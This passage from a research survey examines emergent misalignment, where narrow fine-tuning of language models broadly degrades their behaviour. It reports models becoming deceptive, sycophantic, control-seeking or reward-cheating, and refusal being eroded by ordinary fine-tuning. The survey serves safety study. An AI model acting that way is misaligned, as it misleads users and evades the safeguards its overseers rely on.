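Small choices in this procedure can change the result substantially. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers from a model trained on bad legal advice. If a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned, the rate was 42.00%, and if it did not, the rate was 26.87%. About 15% of the answers must therefore have scored exactly 30. Judges favour round numbers, so it helps to average over all the scores a judge might have given:

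s = Σ i p(i) / Σ p(i),

where p(i) is the probability that the judge assigns to the score i. A judge that gives 30 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4 then yields a score of 26. With this method the rate was 32.71% under either rule.

The measured rate also depends on the judge and on how borderline scores are treated. For the model trained on unpopular tastes, it ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% on identical answers. The usual instructions may also bias the judge, since they describe the researcher as "worried it might be harmful".

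These problems make comparisons of rates between studies unreliable, but they don't account for the effect. Betley and colleagues checked that their judge could distinguish a model instructed to be evil from one instructed to be helpful and harmless, and they broadly agreed with its ratings when they read answers themselves. Wang and colleagues still found the effect using 44 questions and a stricter definition of misalignment, which required malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. They also read high-scoring answers from every model they called misaligned.

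A small set of questions can make a narrow change look broad. With eight equally weighted questions, a model that always gives a misaligned answer to one and never to the others gets an overall misalignment score of 12.5%. Misalignment does vary from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found it "broad (yet uneven)", and could predict alignment scores in some detail from the activations each question produced in the model before the narrow fine-tuning.

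Answers can also count as emergent misalignment when they only repeat the training task. For example, a model trained on reckless financial advice may give more of it when someone asks how to make money quickly. Turner and colleagues checked for this and found that 90% of the misaligned answers from their sports-trained model were not about sport. Training on the financial data did make answers about money more common, however, and some of the eight questions invite such answers.

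Lost ability can also look like malice. If a damaged model wrongly tells a user that a dangerous dose of medicine is safe, the judge rates the answer as harmful, although the model may only have become worse at medicine. The coherence score does not detect this loss of ability, because a fluent answer can still be wrong.

### Eight kinds of misalignment

The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* addresses several of these problems. It replaces the single rate with eight: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It uses 3,202 test items and leaves out those on the subject of the fine-tuning data. Two judges from different companies score the answers, and separate tests measure knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following.

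For each behaviour, the benchmark reports the change as a share of the room left for deterioration:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. A rise from 50% to 71%, for example, gives a Δ of 0.42. The main results, averaged over thirteen fine-tuning datasets, include:

| Model | Average of eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Change in ability, percentage points |
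|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

Lost ability may explain part of Ministral's score, but it cannot explain the shifts in general. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability as Ministral but shifted far less, while Llama-3.3-70B lost little ability but shifted more than Gemma-3-4B. The share of coherent answers also fell, by as much as 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. Since the benchmark excludes incoherent answers, the answers it scores in such cases may be unrepresentative.

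The two newest models shifted least. Gemma-4-31B had a low average shift but a large increase in deception. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, even though its adapters learned the training data. The paper's suggested explanation is that only 16 of the model's 64 layers use full attention, and LoRA did not alter the mechanism that moves information between tokens in the other 48. If that is right, the result is weak evidence about whether newer models are safer under other kinds of fine-tuning. Chance differences between runs could also affect the ranking, since each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

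The old eight-question rate still correlates well with the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84 across the 104 fine-tuned models), but it is much less informative about the kind of change. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of zero on the eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on a set of wrong mathematical answers also gave a rate of zero but raised deception by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the old questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

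### Why content, intent and format matter

For twelve of its thirteen datasets, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also trained a control copy of each model on the same questions with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. These copies showed almost no increase in misalignment. If trained models were so sensitive that any fine-tune could change their behaviour broadly, whatever the training data, at least some of the controls should have shown comparable shifts.

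A defender can reply that training on good answers changes the weights less, because those answers resemble what the model would have written already. Rao and colleagues provide some evidence for this, having found smaller gradients when they trained Qwen2.5-14B on sound financial advice than on risky advice. The same reply might also explain the educational control, since insecure code is less surprising after a request for it. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare fine-tunes that moved the weights equally far.

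Models fine-tuned on different data showed different kinds of misalignment, each recognisably connected to the training data. Differences in how strongly fine-tuning pushed the models do not easily explain this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that, in Wang and colleagues' models, training on insecure code tended to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on bad advice produced directly harmful recommendations. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to cheat misbehaved when it could gain a reward and otherwise appeared aligned.

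Sensitivity to format is harder to interpret. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned their Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. In the initial experiment, the misalignment largely disappeared within 40 safe examples and did not return when the risky advice resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. A superficial property of the text had changed the outcome, but this does not clearly show that the system is delicate. Answer length is a consistent feature of thousands of examples, so training on it pushes the weights repeatedly in related directions, unlike random noise.

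Of the datasets, those of unpopular tastes and scatological answers are still the easiest to explain by undirected sensitivity. But their content may also matter, because a model could have learned in pretraining to associate odd or crude remarks with hostile speakers. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one copy of a model on unpopular tastes and another on popular ones, moving the weights the same distance in both. Similar rates of misalignment in the two copies would support undirected sensitivity, while a higher rate in the copy trained on unpopular tastes would support a learned association.

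## Is the sudden onset of misalignment a phase transition?

Broad misalignment can appear within a small part of a fine-tuning run. Turner and colleagues misaligned a Qwen model with a single rank-1 adapter and found that the direction the adapter was learning turned sharply within a narrow window of training steps. When they scaled up adapters saved during training, the model's behaviour also changed abruptly around that window, and they described the change as a phase transition.

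### The turn in the rank-1 adapter

A rank-1 adapter adds the vector

s (a·z) b

to the output of one matrix. Here z is the signal entering the matrix, a and b are the two trained vectors, and s is a fixed scaling factor. The input determines how much the adapter adds, but the addition always lies along b. Training therefore amounts to finding a useful direction b and making it long enough to affect the answers.

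Rao and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, describe how to detect a turn. At each step t, they compare the adapter vector with its values five steps earlier and five steps later:

C(t) = cos(b_(t−5) − b_t, b_(t+5) − b_t).

If b moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and C is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1. Steps where b hardly moves are left out, because noise would determine the angle.

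Scaling up a saved adapter means increasing s without further training. Early in training, b may already point in a harmful direction but be too short to change many answers. Increasing s compensates for b's short length, which helps show when the direction became harmful, but it does not show that the unscaled model changed suddenly.

A fast turn does not require the critical point of a phase transition either. Gradient descent can pass near a saddle point, where the loss curves upward in one direction and downward in another. Suppose movement in the first direction shrinks by 10% at each step, while movement in the second grows by 10%. The path then swings from 10° to 80° away from the first direction in about 17 steps, even though the same rule applies at every step.

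In their rerun, Rao and colleagues saw C spike near step 200 of the first round of training on risky financial advice, but not in later rounds. The spike did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. Smaller peaks and troughs occurred throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. However, the misalignment scores they cite for this comparison come from rank-32 adapters, while the spike comes from the rank-1 adapter. They also tested the adapters at their trained strength, whereas the abrupt change Turner and colleagues found depended on scaling. The rerun casts doubt on the turn as a general marker of misalignment, but it doesn't rule out the original observation.

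### A steady rise that looks abrupt

The simplest alternative explanation to a phase transition is the way a model turns scores into probabilities. If an answer has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). When a model chooses between two answers, raising the score of one by a fixed amount raises its log-odds by the same amount.

Suppose that fine-tuning raises the log-odds of a misaligned answer by 0.1 at every step, starting from −7. The log-odds reach −2 after 50 steps and 0 after 70, so the rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.1% to 12% and then to 50%. The last 20 steps add about three times as much to the rate as the first 50, although every step has the same effect on the log-odds. Rao and colleagues sampled 400 answers at each checkpoint they tested. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of that size would most likely contain no misaligned answers, which makes the early part of the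 curve look flat.

Scaling the adapter exaggerates the effect. If the log-odds start at −7 (a rate of 0.1%) and the unscaled adapter raises them by only 0.02 per step, the rate after 100 steps is 0.7%. With the adapter scaled fivefold, the log-odds after 100 steps would be +3 and the rate 95%.

There is good evidence that the log-odds of a behaviour change roughly linearly with steering strength when researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of a fixed direction to its activations. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) assumed this relationship when they steered Llama-3.1-8B toward personas such as a psychopathic one. Their predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Small changes in strength could therefore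 cause large but predictable changes in behaviour. A scaled rank-1 adapter is similar to steering because it also adds multiples of one direction, but Bigelow and colleagues did not test fine-tuning.

Scoring rules can make the onset of misalignment look more sudden. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises an argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that pass-or-fail scores can turn smooth improvement into a step. Counting an answer as misaligned only when its alignment score falls below 30 can do the same. However, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some jumps remain under a smoother measure, as two separate clusters of results across random seeds.

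If misalignment builds up steadily, other measures should change before the misalignment rate does. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o's activations, so named because it responds most to speech by morally questionable characters. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, while measured misalignment was still 0%. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) predicted misalignment from changes in activations along seven directions, including honesty and power-seeking. In 20 of 24 runs that became misaligned, their monitor raised an alarm by the checkpoint where the misalignment rate passed 6%.

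Zhang and colleagues also found a mostly smooth relationship between misalignment and training loss. In most of their runs, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell.

None of these studies tracked the log-odds of misaligned answers directly. Researchers could do this by recording the probability that the model assigns to a fixed set of such answers at every checkpoint. A sharp bend in the log-odds, not just in the rate of misaligned answers, would be evidence of a real change of regime.

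### Does everything change at once?

In a single phase transition, every quantity tied to the order parameter should change at the same point. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested something close to this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical and mathematical data with no errors, mild errors or strong errors, saved a checkpoint every two steps, and had another model score each checkpoint from 0 to 100, separately for hallucination (making up facts) and malicious behaviour.

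In the medical runs with bad data, the hallucination score rose from step 2 and peaked at about 95. Malicious answers began at steps 14–16, only 3–4% of the way through training. By step 20, the malice score was 31 with mild errors and 47 with strong ones. Park and colleagues report that hallucination led malice by 18–22 checkpoints, or 36–44 steps, but the onsets they give are only 12–14 steps apart, so the order is clearer than the size of the gap. In the runs on bad mathematical data, the hallucination score passed 60 while the malice score stayed below 1.

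The medical pattern could arise without any transition if training raised the log-odds of hallucination and malice at the same steady rate. If hallucination starts at −2, malice starts at −7, and both rise by 0.5 per step, hallucination reaches 50% at step 4 and malice at step 14. In the mathematical runs, malice hardly rose at all. The training data must have changed the two behaviours by different amounts, so a single order parameter cannot describe both. Two separate transitions remain possible, but *Emergent Misalignment* describes the overall change as gradual.

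Misalignment can also appear much later in training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* compared models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code, saving checkpoints during a run of about 40 steps. In the runs that became misaligned, the last checkpoint without a significant difference between the model and its secure-code copy came between steps 8 and 36. By then the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. The paper cites similar work by Arnold and Lörch, who found that changes in alignment made up about 3% of the total change in behaviour and that alignment deteriorated last, after style and persona.

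Part of this delay may come from the test itself. The sample is too small for a slight difference in alignment to be statistically significant, so a steady decline would also appear to begin late. The onset also varied between random seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

### How physicists test for a transition

To identify a phase transition, physicists choose an order parameter and a control parameter, then compare systems of different sizes, because a steep curve from one size is not enough. The magnetisation of a small magnet changes gradually around the critical temperature, but in a larger magnet it changes over a narrower range of temperatures and the susceptibility has a taller peak. Doubling the side length of a two-dimensional Ising magnet halves the width of this range and multiplies the height of the peak by about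 3.4. In a crossover, which is a gradual change between two regimes, the peak eventually stops growing as the system gets larger.

Systems also recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a continuous transition. First-order transitions, such as freezing, instead show hysteresis, and repeated trials near the threshold may split into two groups, one in each phase, with few results in between.

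Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied the size tests to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. The task was addition modulo a prime number p, which works like adding hours on a clock with p hours. They kept the design of a small transformer fixed and used p as the size of the system. The control parameter was the fraction f of all possible sums included in training. Their order parameter was

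m = ln[(v₁ + … + v₅) / (v₆ + … + v_d)],

where v_j is the share of the variance in the network's internal signals that lies along the j-th strongest direction. It is large when a few directions account for most of the variance.

They trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 primes and 10 training fractions, then examined the region around the threshold with larger primes and more closely spaced fractions. The rise in m became steeper as p increased. They also calculated a version of the Binder cumulant,

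U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the brackets denote averages over the 50 networks. At a transition, curves of U against f for different sizes should cross at nearly the same point. They crossed around f = 0.39 on the first grid and 0.42 on the finer one.

The variance of m between networks served as a measure of susceptibility, and its peak kept growing with p. In the finer experiment, a power law fitted this growth better than a curve that levels off, by 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard way to compare fitted models. This corresponds to a relative likelihood of more than 4,000 to 1.

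The evidence for a transition is much stronger here than for misalignment, but the primes range only from 53 to 397, so the peak could still level off at larger sizes. The two estimates of the critical fraction also differ by more than the spread of crossings on the finer grid. At the largest sizes, U falls below zero, which suggests a first-order transition, but the networks do not split into the two groups expected in such a transition. Bi and colleagues leave the type of transition open and tested only one small transformer design on modular arithmetic.

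They also measured where training ended up for different amounts of data, not how suddenly a network changed during a run. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used training time as the control parameter. They trained a two-layer network 30 times and found that the variance between runs in the sum of the squared weights peaked at epoch 118 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145.

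A peak of this kind is weak evidence when all the networks have the same size. Suppose that every run follows the same smooth curve S(t), but some runs are slightly ahead of others. If their timing varies with standard deviation σ_t, the variance between runs is approximately

(dS/dt)² σ_t².

This peaks wherever the curve is steepest, with or without a transition. Chen and colleagues themselves describe their thermodynamic terms as effective descriptions.

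### Which tests have researchers tried for misalignment?

The share of misaligned answers is an obvious order parameter, but different kinds of misalignment can change separately. Nghiem and colleagues offer another candidate, measured from the model's activations. In four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, one combination of their seven directions explained 78.6% of the variation in how fine-tuning changed the activations. But this combination alone does not separate aligned models from misaligned ones. Two fine-tuned Llama models had moved about equally far along it, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

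No published study appears to show that misalignment sets in more sharply as size increases, as Bi and colleagues showed for grokking. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and how misaligned it became, but this concerns the amount of misalignment, not the width of the window in which it appears. Models of different sizes also differ in their pretraining. Bi and colleagues avoided parameter count as a measure of size for a similar reason, because changing it also changes the kind of model.

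Fluctuations have received little attention. Three models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* became significantly misaligned with one random seed but not with the other, which might suggest a threshold, but two seeds are too few to show either a peak in variance or two distinct groups. Zhang and colleagues saw larger fluctuations in alignment when the training loss was low, but did not identify a peak.

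Even a clear peak could be misleading if researchers measured it in the rate of misaligned answers. When the log-odds change by a small amount, the rate p changes by about p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is about 0.001 at log-odds of −7, 0.1 at −2 and 0.25 at 0. The rate is therefore most responsive to log-odds at 50% in any model, and this peak does not grow with model size.

The closest test outside grokking is in *The Viscosity of Logic*, which varied the strength setting β in preference training. Mistral-7B's results on logic questions varied most across five seeds at β = 0.006. Llama-2-7B's varied far less at that setting, and Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly across the range. The three models were about the same size, and the questions measured ability, not misalignment.

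The same paper tested for hysteresis by training some copies for 200 steps at β = 0.01 and others for 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at β = 0.01. The copies first trained at 0.02 did worse on logic, but they had also trained for twice as long. A fair comparison would need copies trained at 0.01 for all 400 steps.

For misalignment itself, the evidence of hysteresis is weak. Rao and colleagues first saw resistance to renewed misalignment, but it was largely due to differences in answer length. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then reversed nearly all the measured misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. A model trapped in a misaligned phase should have been harder to realign, although some behaviours on a broader test did not return fully to their original levels. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate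 during training. At similar training losses, these different paths did not lead to substantially better alignment.

No one seems to have tested whether a model's behaviour takes longer to settle near the threshold. Researchers could fine-tune copies of a model on mixtures with different shares of bad data until each copy's behaviour settles. If the transition is continuous, the copies trained near the critical share should take longest to settle, and the delay should grow with the size of the system.

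### Crossing a transition or starting near one

The criticality hypothesis requires the pretrained model to be near a threshold already, so that a small change to its weights is enough to cross it. Even a proven transition during fine-tuning would not establish this. Water at 20 °C is far from boiling, but it will boil if someone keeps heating it. Similarly, fine-tuning on thousands of similar examples could carry a model across a threshold that was distant at the start.

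Studies of grokking suggest that a network may pass through a critical point while learning but not remain there when training ends. Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, simulated how large gradients would spread through a network's parameters in avalanches. The size of the largest avalanche grew as N^D, where N is the number of parameters. In transformers learning modular addition, D averaged 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 afterwards, crossing 1 around the time the network generalised. In networks that did not grok, D stayed above 1. Random, uncorrelated gradients also give a D of about 1, so only the crossing is possible evidence of criticality. A companion study, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), describes a "brief critical reorganization rather than sustained criticality".

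The timing of misalignment is weak evidence of how near a pretrained model is to a threshold. The number of training steps is a poor measure of distance, because the learning rate, the batch size and the consistency of the examples all affect how far the weights move. A model that becomes misaligned after 3% of training therefore did not necessarily start closer to a threshold than one that becomes misaligned after learning most of the task.

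A better test would start with the pretrained model, add a very small multiple of the direction that fine-tuning later learns, and measure how much the log-odds of misaligned answers change per unit of distance in the weights. Researchers could repeat this with random directions and with models of different sizes. A model that responded strongly to the learned direction but weakly to nearly all others could still be near a critical point, since a magnet near its critical temperature also responds strongly only to certain disturbances. To distinguish criticality from the effect of an ordinary learned direction, researchers would also need to find collective signs of criticality, such as a response that grows with system size and slower recovery from disturbances.

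## What explains the breadth of the shift: general sensitivity or shared directions?

Even if a network is very sensitive to changes in its weights, fine-tuning it on one subject may not affect its behaviour on others. How far the effect spreads depends on whether the weight changes that fit the training examples also alter the outputs on other inputs.

A linear model with one output makes this easy to see. Suppose that f(x) = θ·x, where θ is the list of weights, and that the training example x′ has length 1. The shortest weight change that raises the output on x′ by r is rx′. On another input x of length 1, the output then moves by

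δf(x) = r (x·x′) = r cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two inputs. If the cosine is 0.3, the output on x moves 30% as far as the output on x′.

If the model is ten times as sensitive, so that f(x) = 10 θ·x, every gradient is ten times larger and a weight change one-tenth as long fits the example. The output on x moves by 10 × (r/10) × cos φ = r cos φ, the same as before. Sensitivity can therefore explain why a fine-tune needs only a small weight change, but not why its effect is broad.

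To first order, the same is true of any network that gradient descent trains until it fits one example. If g and g′ are the weight gradients of the outputs on x and x′, then

δf(x) = r (g·g′) / ‖g′‖² = r (‖g‖ / ‖g′‖) cos φ,

where φ is now the angle between the gradients. A scale that all gradients share cancels out, but a difference in scale doesn't. Premise 3 therefore requires gradients that point in similar directions, and the spillover is larger if the model is more sensitive on the other inputs than on the training examples.

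### Tangent-space overlap

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, extend this reasoning to several examples and to nonlinear models. Let J_S be the Jacobian of the outputs on all the fine-tuning examples with respect to the weights. The fine-tuning tangent space contains every weight change that one can make by combining the gradients in J_S. For inputs that the fine-tune was not meant to affect, they define

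K = E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)],

so that vᵀKv is the average squared movement of those outputs under a small weight change v. The tangent-space overlap γ is the square root of the smallest value of vᵀKv among changes of length 1 in the tangent space. It is the least that such a change can move the other outputs.

Their theorem gives a lower limit on spillover:

½ E‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖² ≥ c (γ‖r₀‖ / σ_max)².

Here r₀ lists the changes needed on the fine-tuning examples, σ_max is the largest singular value of J_S, and c is a constant. The theorem assumes a squared-error loss and gradient descent with small steps. It also assumes that no example's gradient is a linear combination of the others, and that the Jacobians change slowly enough near the starting weights for a linear approximation to hold throughout training.

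Every step of gradient descent combines gradients at the fine-tuning examples, so the total weight change stays close to the tangent space. To fit the examples, that change must have a length of at least roughly ‖r₀‖/σ_max. Each unit of length moves the other outputs by at least γ. The rest of the proof shows that errors from nonlinearity are too small to cancel this movement. Multiplying all the gradients by ten multiplies both γ and σ_max by ten, so the limit stays the same, as in the linear example.

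The limit weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, because γ describes the direction with the least effect on other inputs. With 6,000 coding tasks, some combination of gradients probably has almost no effect on unrelated questions, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The actual spillover can still be large, because examples that all push the weights the same way move them along their shared direction rather than the one γ describes.

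Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on linear regression, two-layer ReLU networks, and a single attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network. In one experiment, each model learned from two populations of inputs, A and B, each lying near its own six-dimensional subspace. They then changed the labels of 32 inputs from A, fine-tuned the model on them, and measured the spillover, meaning how far the model's outputs on B moved. Spillover rose with the number of directions the two subspaces shared. Penalising changes to the weights made the update smaller, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large.

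In another experiment, A and B had the same average, but B had up to 80 times the variance. Spillover grew as B became more distant from A. This has to happen in the linear model, because larger inputs have larger gradients. The experiment shows that uneven sensitivity can enlarge spillover, but not that distant inputs have similar gradients.

None of these models is a language model, but Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured a related overlap in one, Qwen2.5-14B. For each test question, Nadaf defined a margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. Nadaf then compared the margin's weight gradient with the first step of fine-tuning. For fine-tuning on insecure code, the cosine between the two was 0.0192, several thousand times larger than the 0.0000029 for a random direction.

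But the overlap did not depend on harmful content. The cosine was 0.0233 for ordinary chat, and 0.0316 for insecure code after Nadaf broke the link between requests and answers. When the code was identical, requests for ordinary help pushed the margin further toward misalignment than educational requests did in 69% of question groups, but the difference was only about 7% of their shared effect. After 375 training steps, the educational copies gave slightly more misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) than the insecure-code copies (1.8–5.2%).

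The overlap at the first step predicted which questions' margins would move most, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The overlap helps explain why training on any text changes unrelated answers far more than random noise does, but not why only some datasets cause broad misalignment.

### Can curvature steer training toward harm?

Fine-tuning might also begin without any overlap and acquire it along the way. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose this to explain why training on harmless data can weaken refusal. (They are a different group from the one that found catastrophic overtraining.) They measure a skill such as refusal by the average log-probability of the desired answers. If the original model is already optimal at the skill, a small weight change Δ lowers this average by about

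½ Δᵀ F Δ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which gives how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to weight changes in each direction.

Their theory requires three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition: a few sensitive directions account for nearly all of F; the first fine-tuning gradient, g, is almost perpendicular to those directions; and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the training path toward them.

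In gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights move in time t by

Δ(t) ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g,

where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions, so movement along them comes from the second term and grows as t². The harm is proportional to the square of that movement and grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply the harm by 16. Such a curve looks flat at first and then steep, although it contains no threshold and needs no critical point.

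The derivation is weak where it uses a quadratic formula for harm, which leaves out terms of third order in the total distance moved. That distance grows as t, so the omitted terms could be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ early in training. The t⁴ law holds only if those terms cancel or are very small.

The experiments by Springer and colleagues mainly address the first condition. They found that a few directions dominated F. They also calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the weight changes of models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights. When all the weights were trainable, risky financial advice and bad medical advice gave scores close to those of openly harmful data, while most ordinary datasets gave lower scores. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harm. The curvature term required too much computation to calculate, so the condition that distinguishes this theory from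 simple overlap remains untested.

Nadaf's measurements suggest that emergent misalignment, at least, may arise without this indirect route. In that model, the gradients overlapped from the first step, and the overlap was related to the movement of the margins in nearly the same way at step 20 as at step 375.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) locate the damage to refusal near the model's output. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra refusal training until it complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. They then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 ordinary instructions. Compliance with the harmful requests rose to 59.6% in a copy trained on 10,000 refusal examples and to 85.7% in one trained on 256.

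They argue that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer leads it to refuse. When they computed scores for the reply's possible first words at each layer, the scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and further. Beginning the reply with a fixed apology lowered compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights, so the model had evidently kept much of what it needed to refuse.

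Their more precise claims about where the damage occurred are less well supported. Replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer activations with the safe model's restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal. But these activations almost completely determine the next word's score, so replacing them would restore most of the preference wherever the damage was.

Guo and colleagues also found that the largest eigenvalue of F for refusals rose 11.2-fold in one of the final layer's matrices, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Part of this rise could occur because the model refuses less often. In a choice between two answers, the gradient of ln p is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. A fall in p from 0.99 to 0.5 would therefore multiply F by 2,500, even if the scores for the two answers responded to the weights exactly as before. But this factor would apply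 to every layer, and the middle layers became less sensitive. The final layers therefore probably changed in some other way as well.

Both theories attribute the fragility of refusal to a small number of directions, but they differ about the model's state before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues assume that a well-aligned model is already sharply curved along those directions. Guo and colleagues found that refusal training reduced the largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers, and that the eigenvalue rose again only after fine-tuning.

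Guo and colleagues also tested whether direct conflict between gradients was necessary by choosing the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of openly harmful data. Compliance in the model with 256 refusal examples then rose to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples. Avoiding the most obvious gradient overlap therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The fine-tune was also not a small disturbance, since the same model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 52.5% after 100 ordinary examples.

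### A character the model already knows

Losing the ability to refuse does not explain why a model gives harmful answers to harmless questions. Several groups have therefore looked inside misaligned models for something that many kinds of harmful answers share.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large set. Theirs learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning on bad data. They then added each of the top 1,000 to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

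The strongest feature was "toxic persona". Several others activated on sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character. A reckless or malicious character makes the bad answers in a narrow dataset more probable, so training strengthens that character, and its other behaviours then appear too. The same features that cause misalignment worked in models fine-tuned on different subjects. This is more informative than the discovery of such features, which is not very surprising because the search was for them.

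Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Differences in activations therefore came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf summarised these differences as a four-dimensional subspace. The average overlap between the subspaces for different subjects was 0.513, where identical subspaces would give 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

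Removing this persona subspace from the activations throughout a narrow fine-tune lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%, while a random addition of the same size had no effect. General sensitivity cannot easily explain these differences, because the random changes disturbed the same layers.

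The result has two limits. Nadaf matched the random subspace to the persona subspace in dimension, but not in how much of the model's normal activity it carried. Removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment does not separate learning that behaviour from its broader effect. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by only 36%, so a misaligned model may also rely on other directions.

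Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared parts as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads (separate units within attention layers) by how much each moved the original model's activations toward a misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five in every copy, whereas random choices would almost never produce even one such match.

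They then replaced the top five heads' contributions with those of the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. Transplanting their contributions from one copy to another recovered, on average, 59% to 119% of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. The tests used only nine prompts, and all three datasets consisted of advice. The copies also shared a starting model and training recipe, which may explain part of the match.

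Rao and colleagues see only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. The interventions on personas and attention heads are stronger evidence than a correlation, but most of them used related models and similar advice data.

### Why training finds the general solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn to give bad medical advice and stay harmless everywhere else. They did this by adding a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Ordinary fine-tuning led to general misalignment, and models trained on different datasets converged on the same direction.

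They found that the general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, withstood perturbations better, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. They describe the general solution as more efficient and more stable.

A simple calculation shows how efficiency can lead to breadth. Suppose that the score s of a harmful medical answer depends on a weight a, which controls harmfulness in general, and a weight b, which controls it only in medicine:

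s = 5a + b.

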